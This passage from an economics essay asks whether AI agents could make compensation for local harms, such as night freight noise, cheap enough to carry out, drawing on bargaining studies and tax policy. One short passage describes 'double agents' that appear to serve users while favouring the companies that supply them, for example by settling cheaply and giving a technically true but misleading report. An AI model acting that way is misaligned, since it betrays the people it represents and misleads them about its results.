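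Other tests have given better figures, though some are less impressive than they look. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins that scored 0.83 to 0.86 on a general social survey, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. But a model given only demographics scored 0.74, and the twins scored 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to decisions about money. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins of individual crowd workers were off by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. The error fell to 0.97 when the model answered only the questions on which it was confident, roughly half of them, and the system passed the rest to the human. A low average error also does not show that a model can tell people apart. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, found that many models stayed close to what they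 would have predicted for anyone.

Models can also be wrong about prices in general. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay from the options they chose when they had no information about the user. People valued each additional floor at about HK$22, and every model's figure was far lower. On another measure, the models' figures were two to four times the human ones.

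Better models may improve on these results, though Peng and colleagues got no improvement from switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difficulty is that the data may not contain the answer. Even a better model can't infer from someone's politics and personality how easily a lorry wakes them. A household's own agent could ask, but *The Coasean Singularity?* warns that people cannot fully describe their preferences and that agents can misunderstand what people tell them.

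### When a prediction sets the payment

Even a much better system would underpay some people. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of $40. If it pays each household its estimate, about half of them get too little. If it spends the whole $1,600 surplus to give each of the twenty households an extra $80, it still has a 37% chance of underpaying at least one. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, so underpayment could be most likely among the households that can least afford it.

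An appeals process would help underpaid households, but heavy sleepers could appeal too. The system would then have to judge their claims, which it was trying to avoid. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in auctions that use predictions. It suggests that a procedure can test predicted values in only two ways, by checking a sample of people or by setting prices from the predictions and risking that they are wrong.

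People will also change the behaviour that the system uses to estimate their losses. If it uses data from bedroom lights or sleep trackers, a heavy sleeper can leave a lamp on at three in the morning or fake a restless night on the tracker. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that incentives to exploit agents' decision rules will grow as markets come to depend on them. In the brain-scan experiment, participants had a reason to cooperate because they were better off if the scanner read them correctly. A system that pays its best estimate of each loss gives people a reason to mislead it, because they receive more if they seem worse hurt than they are.

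The system could limit itself to data recorded before anyone knew about the payments. This would work well for the first project, but by the second, residents would know that their sleep records might be worth money.

### What the system would have to know

For each twin in Peng and colleagues' study, a person spent about 145 minutes answering questions about their personality, finances, religion and cognitive abilities. To estimate losses from noise accurately, a system might also need medical records and microphones in bedrooms. Some people would mind this intrusion more than the lorries. If each of the twenty households values its lost privacy at more than $80, the investigation uses up the whole surplus.

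The system could compensate people for that loss as well, but it would first have to find out how much each person values privacy, which is also private information. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) analyses a seller who cuts prices in return for the right to sell customers' data. If the customers who value the product most also mind the data use most, a discount that just satisfies the most reluctant buyer undercompensates the people who lose the most privacy.

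Collected data can also leak. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) notes that the best algorithms for learning to set trading prices depend so heavily on individual data that an observer can easily recover some of it. The paper develops versions that limit what anyone can learn about a single person. But an exact payment can reveal private information even if the algorithm leaks nothing. If number 14 receives $220 and the house next door receives $20, anyone who sees both payments can guess that somebody at number 14 sleeps badly.

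Residents also gain money from secrecy. When the system cannot tell households apart and somebody covers the $400 shortfall, each heavy sleeper receives $220 for a loss of $20. A system that knows everyone's exact loss can pay a heavy sleeper $20 and give the other $200 to someone else. She is no worse off than she would be on a quiet street, but she has lost her bargaining power. Exact knowledge is therefore safer in a system whose rules already guarantee residents a share of the surplus.

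Sometimes the system can avoid the investigation by offering a choice. Suppose the $130 soundproof windows from the earlier example would restore quiet nights in any of the twenty houses. The system offers each household either the windows or $30 in cash. Light sleepers take the windows, which spare them a $220 loss. Heavy sleepers take the cash, because quiet is worth only $20 to them. The bill is $1,600, nobody is worse off, and the system learns only which option each household picked. If the windows also keep the house warm, some heavy sleepers may want them too, but even twenty sets would cost only $2,600.

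## Can AI agents make bargaining cheap enough to reach everyone affected?

Even if every household in the freight district knew exactly what it needed, somebody would still have to find all 100 households, get them to agree and make sure everyone kept to the agreement. The surplus is only $16 per household, and an hour of a lawyer's time for each one would cost many times that.

### Coase on the cost of making a deal

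Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, first asked what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he counts it as part of the cost of keeping another steer. If the law does not, the farmer will offer him money to keep fewer cattle, and turning that money down costs him just as much. Either way, he keeps the extra steer only if it is worth more than the crops it eats.

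The argument assumes that the law has settled who holds which right, because two people cannot easily trade something that neither clearly owns. It also assumes that private information does not prevent deals that would benefit both sides, though Myerson and Satterthwaite later showed that it can. Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive and spent most of the article on the consequences. If a deal costs more to make than it is worth, the right stays with whoever the law gave it to, even if someone else values it more.

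Of these costs, AI agents probably reduce negotiation costs the most. If each of the eighty households that want the freight had to talk to each of the twenty beside the route, they would need 1,600 conversations. At $1 each, these would use up the whole $1,600 surplus, but at one cent each they would cost $16. *The Coasean Singularity?* adds that agents are limited by computing power rather than time. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect agents to hold many negotiations at once and to start bargaining over a summer rental well over a year ahead.

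Finding everyone affected is harder. An agent can message every address on the route in a second, but somebody has to know that the noise also wakes a nurse two streets away. Easy messaging also makes it easier for one person to pose as many. If the scheme pays $130 to each resident who comes forward, a person can collect another $130 for each resident they invent. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that check whether each account belongs to a different human being, for example by scanning irises, but these work only if most people join.

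Enforcement is easy to automate when both sides' obligations are digital, but a night freight deal also depends on what happens in the street. A program can pay the residents whenever a lorry passes, but to check whether the lorry was as quiet as the haulier promised, it needs a microphone that both the haulier and the residents trust.

### Krier's market in nuisances

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, has proposed a system that would address all three costs. Everyone would have a personal agent that learns what bothers them and how much. If a child had asthma, the family's agent would quote a higher price for diesel lorries to enter the street. A lorry's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour, then either pay the residents or reroute the lorry. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, the agents would drop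 the price to zero.

Krier wants agents to be able to switch to a vote in which everyone counts equally, so that money doesn't decide questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. He also wants public money to pay for poor people's agents, perhaps through vouchers like Sweden's school vouchers or through an allowance of computing power that people can use as they like.

Krier relies on reputation and escrow to make people keep their promises. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the conditions for payment are met. The state backs up these arrangements. Its courts would force a haulier to pay a fee its agent had agreed to, and its laws would ban risks that nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as an engineered pandemic.

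The research funder ARIA is trying to build some of the tools. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), borrows Krier's example of a pollution fee. A contract over two pence of fumes isn't worth drafting, so a council either closes the street to vehicles or leaves residents to breathe the fumes. ARIA wants agents that can work out what their users require, negotiate, choose a secure way to carry out the deal and prove afterwards what they did. One of its examples is a lender that sees a person's financial history and then proves that it has deleted the data. A similar arrangement could protect the sleep records that a compensation scheme might need.

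ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, which has nearly £50 million in funding, is due to open a UK test site in early 2027. Agents there will run small businesses with real products and payments while other teams try to exploit their weaknesses. The programme focuses on coordination and leaves the AI industry to make agents capable and faithful to their users. Its tools might therefore prove that an agent kept a contract without proving that the user would have wanted it.

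### Does the bargaining club make people honest?

Krier also proposes a *bargaining club* to deal with residents who hold out for an absurd price. Each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and the software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says that honesty is then the best strategy, because an inflated figure could make the deal fail and everyone receives the same price anyway.

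We can test this on the freight district. The twenty residents need $120 each, or $2,400 in total. They don't know how much the eighty will pay, but they think all totals from $2,400 to $4,000 are equally likely. Every deal in that range is worth making. The table shows what happens when each resident picks the claim that is best for her, given what the others claim.

| How the residents are paid | Total they ask for | Chance of a deal |
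|---|---|---|
| Each gets what she claims | about $3,924 | 5% |
| All get equal shares of the total claimed | $3,200 | 50% |
| All claim honestly | $2,400 | 100% |

When each resident gets what she claims, she keeps every extra dollar she asks for, while the other nineteen share the risk of losing the deal. All twenty ask for about $196, and the deal nearly always fails. With equal shares, an extra dollar on her claim raises her own payment by only five cents. She can no longer profit at her neighbours' expense, so the club does a lot to control holdouts. But if they all claim honestly, each resident gets exactly $120 and gains nothing, so they all prefer to risk losing the deal for a higher price. They do best by asking for $160 each, which causes half of the worthwhile deals to fail.

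Another version of the club would give residents no reason to misstate their claims. The haulier commits to a price per household before anyone opens the claims, and the deal goes ahead if no claim is above that price. A resident's claim then affects whether she accepts the price, but not how much she is offered. But the price has to satisfy the household with the highest minimum. If each household's minimum is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $240, a price of $200 has a five-in-six chance of satisfying any one household but only a 2.6% chance of satisfying all twenty.

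The fee that Krier would charge on claimed prices is hard to set. Suppose a haulier needs only one resident's consent, and the most he would pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $240. If quiet is worth $120 to her, a 50% fee makes $120 her best claim, because the fee rate equals her chance of a sale at that price. But under the same fee, a neighbour who values quiet at $220 would do best to claim $170, so a haulier could buy her quiet for $50 less than it is worth to her. No single rate would make the true value the best claim for both residents.

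Under his rule, a group that vetoes must reimburse the people who lose out, which gives those people a reason to lie about their losses. If the eighty expect reimbursement, each can claim the freight was worth $500 instead of $50, and the twenty would owe $40,000 for keeping their street quiet.

### What happens when everyone has an agent

If bargaining is nearly free, people will do much more of it. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Agents should also make prices easier to compare, but firms may respond by making them harder to understand. For instance, a haulier could offer residents $150, with deductions for quiet weeks and a clause that lets him run more lorries in December. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would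 be better off overall.

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors. Customers got better matches when a language model read their written descriptions of what they needed than when they filled in a standard form. But when every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, which implies about a fifth as many replies in total. Net welfare fell by 88%.

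Adding prices to the market recovered most of the loss, because customers could show how much they wanted a match without contacting everyone. This result comes from a simulation, and the exact percentages depend on its setup. Adding prices to a compensation scheme could also leave small losses uncompensated. If filing a claim costs $5, a household that loses $4 will not file, so a project that costs 10,000 households $4 each could do $40,000 of harm without compensating anyone.

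### How well agents bargain

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with AI agents in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, from 10 cents to $1. In each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap and the other two decide whether to accept it. Qian and colleagues measured the results against the best redistribution of chips that leaves no player worse off, which is the standard a compensation scheme has to meet.

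Agents that the researchers programmed specifically for the game did best. They used Bayesian statistics to update their estimates of the other players' values after each trade, and they achieved 74% of the possible gains in the two-colour version. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which seemed fair to them. The language models made offers that others readily accepted, sometimes giving up as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals lost them money. A resident would not want an agent like that to negotiate compensation for her lost sleep. But both models are now more than two years old, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's agents bargain.

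In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used a similar game to study whether people would let an AI bargain for them. The 243 participants played once with an adviser that suggested moves, once with a coach that commented on their plans and once with a delegate that acted without asking. They could always ignore the AI. In earlier games without AI, groups had obtained about 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised that share by about 8 percentage points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing three tools. The adviser and the coach made almost no difference, partly because people changed or ignored good suggestions.

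Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the adviser for another game, and only 19% chose the delegate. Many wanted to stay in control. That is reasonable when the deal concerns someone's home, but a resident who insists on approving the offer for every lorry will spend much of the time her agent was supposed to save.

The closest thing to a field trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated without asking anyone for approval, and one bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods and, on average, rated the deals as fair.

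Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling it and $38 when the weaker one was. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect. People gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness scores, so those with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were doing worse.

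The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade, and they could turn down any item whose price they disliked. The twenty households don't have that option, because they need a street. The trial therefore shows that agents can handle ordinary buying and selling, which is easier than reaching everyone a decision harms.

People may also treat a household differently if an AI bargains for it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, the players with the AI label earned about 18% less. The gap was almost as large when the instructions said the AI was acting for a human. It remained in deals that all three players accepted, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would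 not remove it. If half the twenty households used agents and the other half bargained for themselves, the households with agents might receive smaller payments for the same noise.

### Letting the neighbours pay

The eighty households that want the freight need to raise at least $2,400 to compensate the twenty, or $30 each. If one household refuses to contribute, the other 79 can cover its share for an extra 38 cents each, and the lorries will still deliver to the household that refused. Every household would therefore like the others to pay.

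The agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if all eighty households join. A household that refuses would then lose the $20 it stood to gain. But this works only if the other 79 would really give up the freight. They would do better to write a new contract without the household that refused, which fast agents could do in a second. Knowing this, the next household can refuse too. This can continue until about 48 households are left, when each must pay the full $50 to raise the $2,400.

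Krier expects agents to form coalitions almost instantly, which would solve the problem of organizing people. But speed makes free-riding easier here, because households would be more likely to believe a threat to cancel the deal if renegotiating it were slow and costly. A compulsory charge would stop households from opting out, but the scheme would then no longer rest on voluntary bargaining.

### When binding offers make things worse

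Side payments sometimes fail to produce an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows everything and contracts are free. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) proved this in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* for games in which players can make binding promises to pay each other depending on what they do.

Consider two haulage firms on the same street. Quiet lorries cost more to run, but a quiet street brings both firms more business. The table shows how much each firm gains compared with the present, when both run loud lorries.

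| | B runs quiet lorries | B runs loud lorries |
|---|---|---|
| A runs quiet lorries | A +$200, B +$200 | A −$100, B +$400 |
| A runs loud lorries | A +$400, B −$100 | $0 for both |

Without payments, each firm does better with loud lorries whatever the other does. Allowing payments may not lead both to choose quiet lorries, even though they would gain $400 between them. A can promise to hand back anything B pays it, which cancels B's offer, and to pay B $110 if B runs quiet lorries while A runs loud ones. B would then gain $10 by switching to quiet lorries and nothing by keeping loud ones, so it switches and A gains $290.

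B can do the same to A. Each firm can therefore hold out for at least $290, but their combined gain cannot exceed $400. So whenever both firms can foresee the offers and end up with quiet lorries, at least one firm has a reason to change its offer. Faster agents would not help, since the example already assumes that making an offer costs nothing.

But the order and form of the offers matter. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can do better in some respects if they take turns making offers. A platform for agents could also accept only contracts that both firms sign, rather than one-sided promises. Both firms would then have good reason to sign a contract to use quiet lorries, because each would gain $200.

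In the laboratory experiments in *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, binding payments reduced the number of conflicts, but 30% of the people who received an offer rejected it, even though theory predicted they would accept. An agent that accepts anything above its user's minimum would misrepresent someone who would rather have no deal than an unfair one.

### Whose side is the agent on?

Even if everyone has an agent, some people's agents could be better than others'. Krier expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But Shahidi and colleagues note that if agents bargain better with more computing power, people may spend more on computing power when more is at stake. A haulier that negotiates with residents of thousands of streets can spread the cost of an excellent agent across all those negotiations, while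 a household may have only a basic agent paid for with a public voucher.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry that this could start an arms race. Money that each side spends on a better bargaining position mostly changes who gets the surplus, so for the district as a whole, much of that money is wasted. If the two sides in the freight district each spent $800 on better agents, they would use up the entire $1,600.

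Even if AI agents cost nothing to use, they could lose the surplus by bargaining too stubbornly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites Thomas Schelling's point that a negotiator can gain by sending someone who is less keen to reach a deal. People can choose an AI agent's goals far more freely than a human's. The twenty households might program their agent to refuse anything below $3,600, while the eighty program theirs to pay no more than $2,800. Either instruction could win a better price against a flexible opponent, but together they prevent a deal that would leave all 100 households better off.

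Even a skilled agent may misunderstand its user. Hadfield and Koh note that in a large market, independent mistakes may cancel out and leave prices about right. An individual household can still lose from its own agent's mistake. If an agent thinks its user needs $90 when she needs $120, and agrees to $100, she is $20 worse off, even if another household receives $20 too much.

An agent might also serve someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr describe "double agents" that appear to work for their users but also favour the companies that built or paid for them. Shahidi and colleagues see a similar risk in agents that a platform supplies to its customers, which they compare to the shoes a bowling alley lends out. Such agents are convenient and well suited to the platform, but they may steer users towards what suits its owner. If the haulier's app provided free agents to the twenty households,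 those agents could settle for $121 each and truthfully report that every household had come out ahead.

Krier trusts competition to solve much of this, because people can leave a bad agent for a better one. But they first have to notice that their agent is bad, and in Anthropic's trial they apparently did not. Stocker and Lehr call for ways to measure what agents achieve for the people they represent. A regulator could do this with Anthropic's method, by giving a household's instructions to several different agents, running the same negotiation with each and comparing the prices. If the household's free agent got $121 and the others got $160, the household would know that using the free agent had cost it $39.

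## Who pays for the transfers, and will they be made?

Most of the schemes so far assume that the eighty households pay when the AI system charges them. But while delivering money is mainly a technical problem, collecting it takes legal authority, and a system that can send $130 to every resident in a second may have no authority to take $35 from anyone else. Even if it has that authority, the council that controls it can decide, once the lorries are running, to spend the money on something else.

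### Why taxes change what people do

A lump-sum charge would take $30 from each of the eighty, whatever they did. According to Coate, governments can rarely use such charges, because they lack the information, face constitutional limits or would spend too much on administration. They usually tax what people earn or buy instead, and people respond by earning or buying less.

Suppose the system charges a fee for each night delivery. Each of the eighty households orders ten deliveries. The first is worth $9.50 to the household, the next $8.50, and so on down to 50 cents, which adds up to the usual $50. The system needs $30 from each household to compensate the twenty. A fee of $3 would raise $30 if nobody changed their orders, but each household would cancel the three deliveries worth less than $3 and pay only $21. A higher fee leads to more cancellations, and the most the system can collect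 from each household is $27.50, by charging $5.50 for each of five deliveries. The household also loses the $12.50 that the five cancelled deliveries were worth to it, and nobody gains that amount. Its total loss is therefore $40, or about $1.45 for each dollar raised.

A subscription to the night service would work better, because a household has no reason to cut back once it has paid. If all eighty households gain $50, a $30 subscription raises the full $2,400. But if forty gain $80 and forty gain only $20, the second group won't subscribe at $30, so the price has to rise to $60 to raise the same amount. The second group then goes without the service and loses gains worth $800 in total.

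Some taxes avoid this problem. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that a tax on something in fixed supply cannot reduce the supply. If night freight makes the land around the depot more valuable, a tax on the value of that land leaves the same amount of land. The tax can pay for compensation only if enough of the gains go to the landowners.

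### The $1.67 limit

The twenty households need $2,400 and the eighty gain $4,000, so the eighty can fully compensate the twenty only if each dollar delivered costs them less than about $1.67 (4,000 ÷ 2,400). This cost includes the dollar itself, administration and whatever people give up when they change their behaviour to avoid the tax.

| Cost to the eighty of each dollar delivered | Total cost | Final result for each of the eighty |
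|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2,400 | +$20 |
| $1.20 | $2,880 | +$14 |
| $1.40 | $3,360 | +$8 |
| about $1.67 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $2.00 | $4,800 | −$10 |

In their study of Chinese imports, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) used a typical estimate that raising a dollar in tax causes about 40 cents of additional economic loss. *The High Costs of the Existing Federal Tax System*, published by Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, gives the same typical figure, within a range from about 20 cents to more than $1. It also puts the cost of tax paperwork at about $550 billion a year. Federal revenue is roughly $5 trillion, so the paperwork adds about 11 cents per dollar raised, on average.

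If raising each dollar costs $1.40 or even $1.51, the freight scheme still works, though each of the eighty keeps less than half of the $20 they would keep if collecting were free. The scheme fails at the top of the range. An AI system could do much of the paperwork, but it could not easily remove the larger cost, which comes from people working or buying less. That cost also grows with the tax rate. In the delivery example, raising the fee from $4.50 to $5.50 brings in another 50 cents from each household but leaves it $5 worse off.

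The council could use general taxes instead of charging the eighty. If the town has 1,000 households, the bill comes to $2.40 each before the extra costs. But 900 of those households neither gain nor lose from the freight, so a tax to compensate the twenty losers would leave those 900 slightly worse off.

Coate notes that later versions of Kaldor's test allow for these difficulties by counting only the taxes and payments a government can use. If the council's only tax costs $2.00 for each dollar delivered, night freight fails this version, even though its gains exceed its losses by $1,600.

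### Compensation for jobs lost to imports

In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports, as part of a bargain for lower tariffs. Together with unemployment insurance, TAA could replace up to 75% of a worker's wage for a year, but for more than six years the government approved none of the 26 applications it received (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*).

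Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Then Congress cut the allowances at President Reagan's request, and his administration judged claims more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in both 1981 and 1982. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009 but let it lapse in 2022.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) faced its largest test when Chinese imports surged after 2000. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that the surge eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs by 2007. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

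In their 2013 study, Autor and colleagues measured how far government payments made up for income lost to Chinese imports. They compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, which differed in how much they made of the goods China had begun to export. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident, of which TAA provided 23 cents. Since residents include children and pensioners, the $58 is equivalent to roughly $80 per working-age adult, or about 15% of the lost income. Most of it came from programmes such as disability insurance and medical benefits, which Congress had not designed to compensate anyone for trade.

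Some economists think these estimates of the damage are too high. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that correcting problems in the analysis tends to reduce the estimated effect by more than half. Smaller job losses would probably also mean smaller increases in benefits, so this criticism does not show that the government replaced a larger share of people's losses.

In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues found that by 2013 new jobs outside manufacturing had made up for the factory jobs lost in the affected towns, but they mostly went to other people, including young adults and immigrants, and often paid less. In 2019 the original manufacturing workers still earned less than similar workers in places with less Chinese competition, though the best-paid third had nearly caught up. An AI system that tracked only total employment in each town would have stopped the payments in 2013, when many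 of the people owed compensation were still worse off.

### Did the help work for those who received it?

Most evaluations of TAA were discouraging. Leibenluft describes a 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica, which estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. But the study followed workers for only four years, and many of them finished training during the Great Recession. Workers who joined TAA may also have differed from the unemployed workers in the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

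Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the last problem. The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their job prospects. Hyman used Census records to follow about 300,000 workers. Those who received TAA gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. About a third of the difference came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

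The yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, and Hyman estimated the programme's annual return at between 0% and 9.1%. His figures leave out any extra layoffs by firms that knew TAA would support their workers. They also compare TAA recipients with other people who had lost their jobs, so the $50,000 is evidence that the help was useful, but not that recipients ended up as well off as if they had kept their jobs.

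### Which failures could better software have prevented?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) required officials to decide whether imports had caused each group of layoffs. Leibenluft reports that even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. During the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative funding every year, so they struggled to keep permanent staff. An AI system could compare a factory's lost sales with import records on the day it announced layoffs, contact everyone affected and start paying them that week. It could also apply one standard to every application, so the result would not depend on the investigator.

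But the standard itself was often the problem. Congress tightened the original wording during negotiations over the 1962 law, the commission in charge interpreted it even more strictly, and the White House did little about it. In the early 1980s, a system that consistently followed its instructions could have quickly rejected more than 85% of applications. Software also could not have made Congress renew the programme in 2022. The 1974 law created a trust fund for TAA that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation.

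Politicians had some reason to pay. Leibenluft cites research by Yotam Margalit on the 2004 election, which found that the incumbent party lost more votes from job losses due to foreign competition than from other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had turned down a greater share of applications for TAA. But politicians who wanted freer trade mainly needed the programme while they were gathering votes for a trade deal. Once the deal had passed, they had less reason to fund it properly.

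### Why gainers may stop paying

Before the council opens the freight route, the twenty residents may be able to delay it by objecting or going to court. The eighty then have a good reason to offer them $2,400 for their consent. Once the route is open and the time for objections has passed, the eighty can keep the deliveries whether they pay or not. If the council depends on their votes, it may stop charging them.

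A court can enforce a promise of compensation between private parties, but a government that makes such a promise can also change the law. Krier takes this difficulty from the economist Daron Acemoglu's work on the "political Coase theorem", which holds that people who can bargain at no cost should agree on efficient policies however political power is divided between them. Acemoglu argued that the theorem fails because people in power cannot commit to not using that power later, and no higher authority can enforce the state's contracts. A group that would lose from an efficient policy may therefore block it, even when the winners sincerely offer generous compensation.

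Suppose the noise costs each of the twenty households $24 a year for five years, and the council promises to pay them that amount every year. Each year there is a 20% chance that the council cancels all remaining payments but keeps the route open. On average, a household receives about $65 of its $120, and it has a 33% chance of getting the full amount. The council could raise the average to $120 by promising about $45 a year, but larger payments would give it more reason to cancel.

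*The Political Coase Theorem* tested the problem in a laboratory experiment. Participants reached better results when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if one side had more than the other. Faster negotiation between AI agents helps people agree on a promise but gives them no reason to keep it. Krier proposes public records of what governments agree to and automated audits of what they do. These would make a broken promise easier to see and more embarrassing, but a government with a secure majority could still break it.

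### Payment in advance, escrow or a permit that can lapse

The simplest protection is to pay all $2,400 before the first lorry runs, so that no later payments can be cancelled. This moves the risk to the eighty. If a new council closes the route after a year, they will have paid for five years of deliveries and received only one year's worth. They also need the money before they have gained anything. If they borrow it for a year at 10%, the interest takes $240 out of the $1,600 surplus.

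With escrow, the eighty set aside the $2,400 at the start, and the residents receive $480 each year while the lorries run. If the route closes early, the rest goes back to the eighty. This is fairer to both sides, but it works only if the council cannot take the money. An account at a bank that the council controls offers little more protection than the original promise. A trust protected by national law is much safer from a local council, but a national government is harder to guard against because it can rewrite that law.

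An AI system that controls both the permit and the payments could instead issue the permit for one night at a time and renew it only after the day's payments reach the residents. Each household would receive about 7 cents a night. If the money stopped, the lorries would stop, and a household could lose no more than one night's compensation. The eighty would have a reason to keep paying for as long as they wanted the deliveries, and they would not need $2,400 in advance.

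This would suit night freight better than the other two arrangements if the council could not easily remove the condition from the system's rules. A court order, or a law that only a larger majority could change, would make removing it harder. But the method works only if the change can be undone. If payments for a dam stop, the losers do not get their flooded fields back. If a company replaces its office staff with AI and stops compensating them three years later, switching off the AI will not restore their old jobs or bring their skills up to date. For changes like these, the losers need the money, or property that will produce it, before the change happens.

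### Sharing the gains from AI

Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to AI that reduces the demand for labour. Such technology can leave both workers and innovators better off only if redistribution is cheap enough and the government carries it out. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider it rational for workers to resist a technology that harms them when they do not expect enough compensation.

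Korinek and Stiglitz think AI can probably benefit everyone, though they do not rule out the opposite. Governments can change patents and other rules as well as taxes. In one of their models, where lump-sum transfers are unavailable, a tax on capital can compensate workers as long as it does not reduce the supply of capital too much. Taxing very large profits may also discourage little work or investment. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked or invested much less if he had known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

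In a perfect market, people would have bought insurance against new technology before they knew whether they would become workers or innovators, and that insurance would now require the winners to pay the losers. Such insurance does not exist, partly because a contract cannot describe an invention that does not exist yet. Innovators could promise to share their gains once they are rich enough, but Korinek and Stiglitz note that workers may reasonably doubt that promise. Workers' bargaining power may also disappear just as the payments fall due, because a strike threatens a company much less once AI has taken over its workers' jobs.

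Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that income from labour, the main source of tax revenue in advanced economies, may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Suppose a town taxes wages at 25% and nothing else. AI cuts total wages from $100 million to $60 million and raises profits by $60 million. After tax, workers lose $30 million, and the town loses $10 million in revenue. Replacing both losses takes $40 million, so the $60 million in new profits can cover them only if each dollar delivered costs at most $1.50. Ignoring the lost revenue would put that limit at $2.00. At the typical cost of $1.40, the owners would pay $56 million and keep $4 million.

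Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. But displaced workers pay these taxes too. With a 20% tax on everything they buy, a payment of $30,000 covers only $25,000 worth of goods, so a system would have to send $36,000 to replace $30,000 of spending. In a later stage, when AI systems use a growing share of resources, governments might tax the systems directly. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a shorter article, recommends distinguishing between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use as a productive investment.

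Korinek and Lockwood also assess sovereign wealth funds and windfall clauses, which are promises by companies to share extremely large profits. Windfall clauses depend more on future goodwill, because a company makes the promise while the profits are still remote and may look for ways out of it when they arrive. If a public fund buys shares in AI companies now, it already owns part of any profits they make later. But the fund could spend its income on something other than the people who lost their jobs, so those people would be safer if they each owned shares in the fund.

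Leibenluft suggests reviving the idea behind the unused trust fund of 1974. The fund for displaced workers would grow with the number of jobs lost, and taxes on those who profit most from AI could help pay for it. He also wants a fixed deadline for approving aid and automatic eligibility for people in high-risk occupations. These rules would prevent many of TAA's delays, but a legislature would still have to be willing to put money into the fund.

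### Replacing each loss or guaranteeing a minimum

As Kanbur proposes, a government could guarantee everyone a minimum income instead of trying to measure individual losses. The table compares the two approaches for three groups of fifty workers, with a minimum of $30,000 a year.

| | Income before AI | Income after AI | Payment that replaces the loss | Payment up to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
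| Each designer | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Each call-centre worker | $35,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Each part-time cleaner | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Total for all 150 | $6.5 million | $3.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

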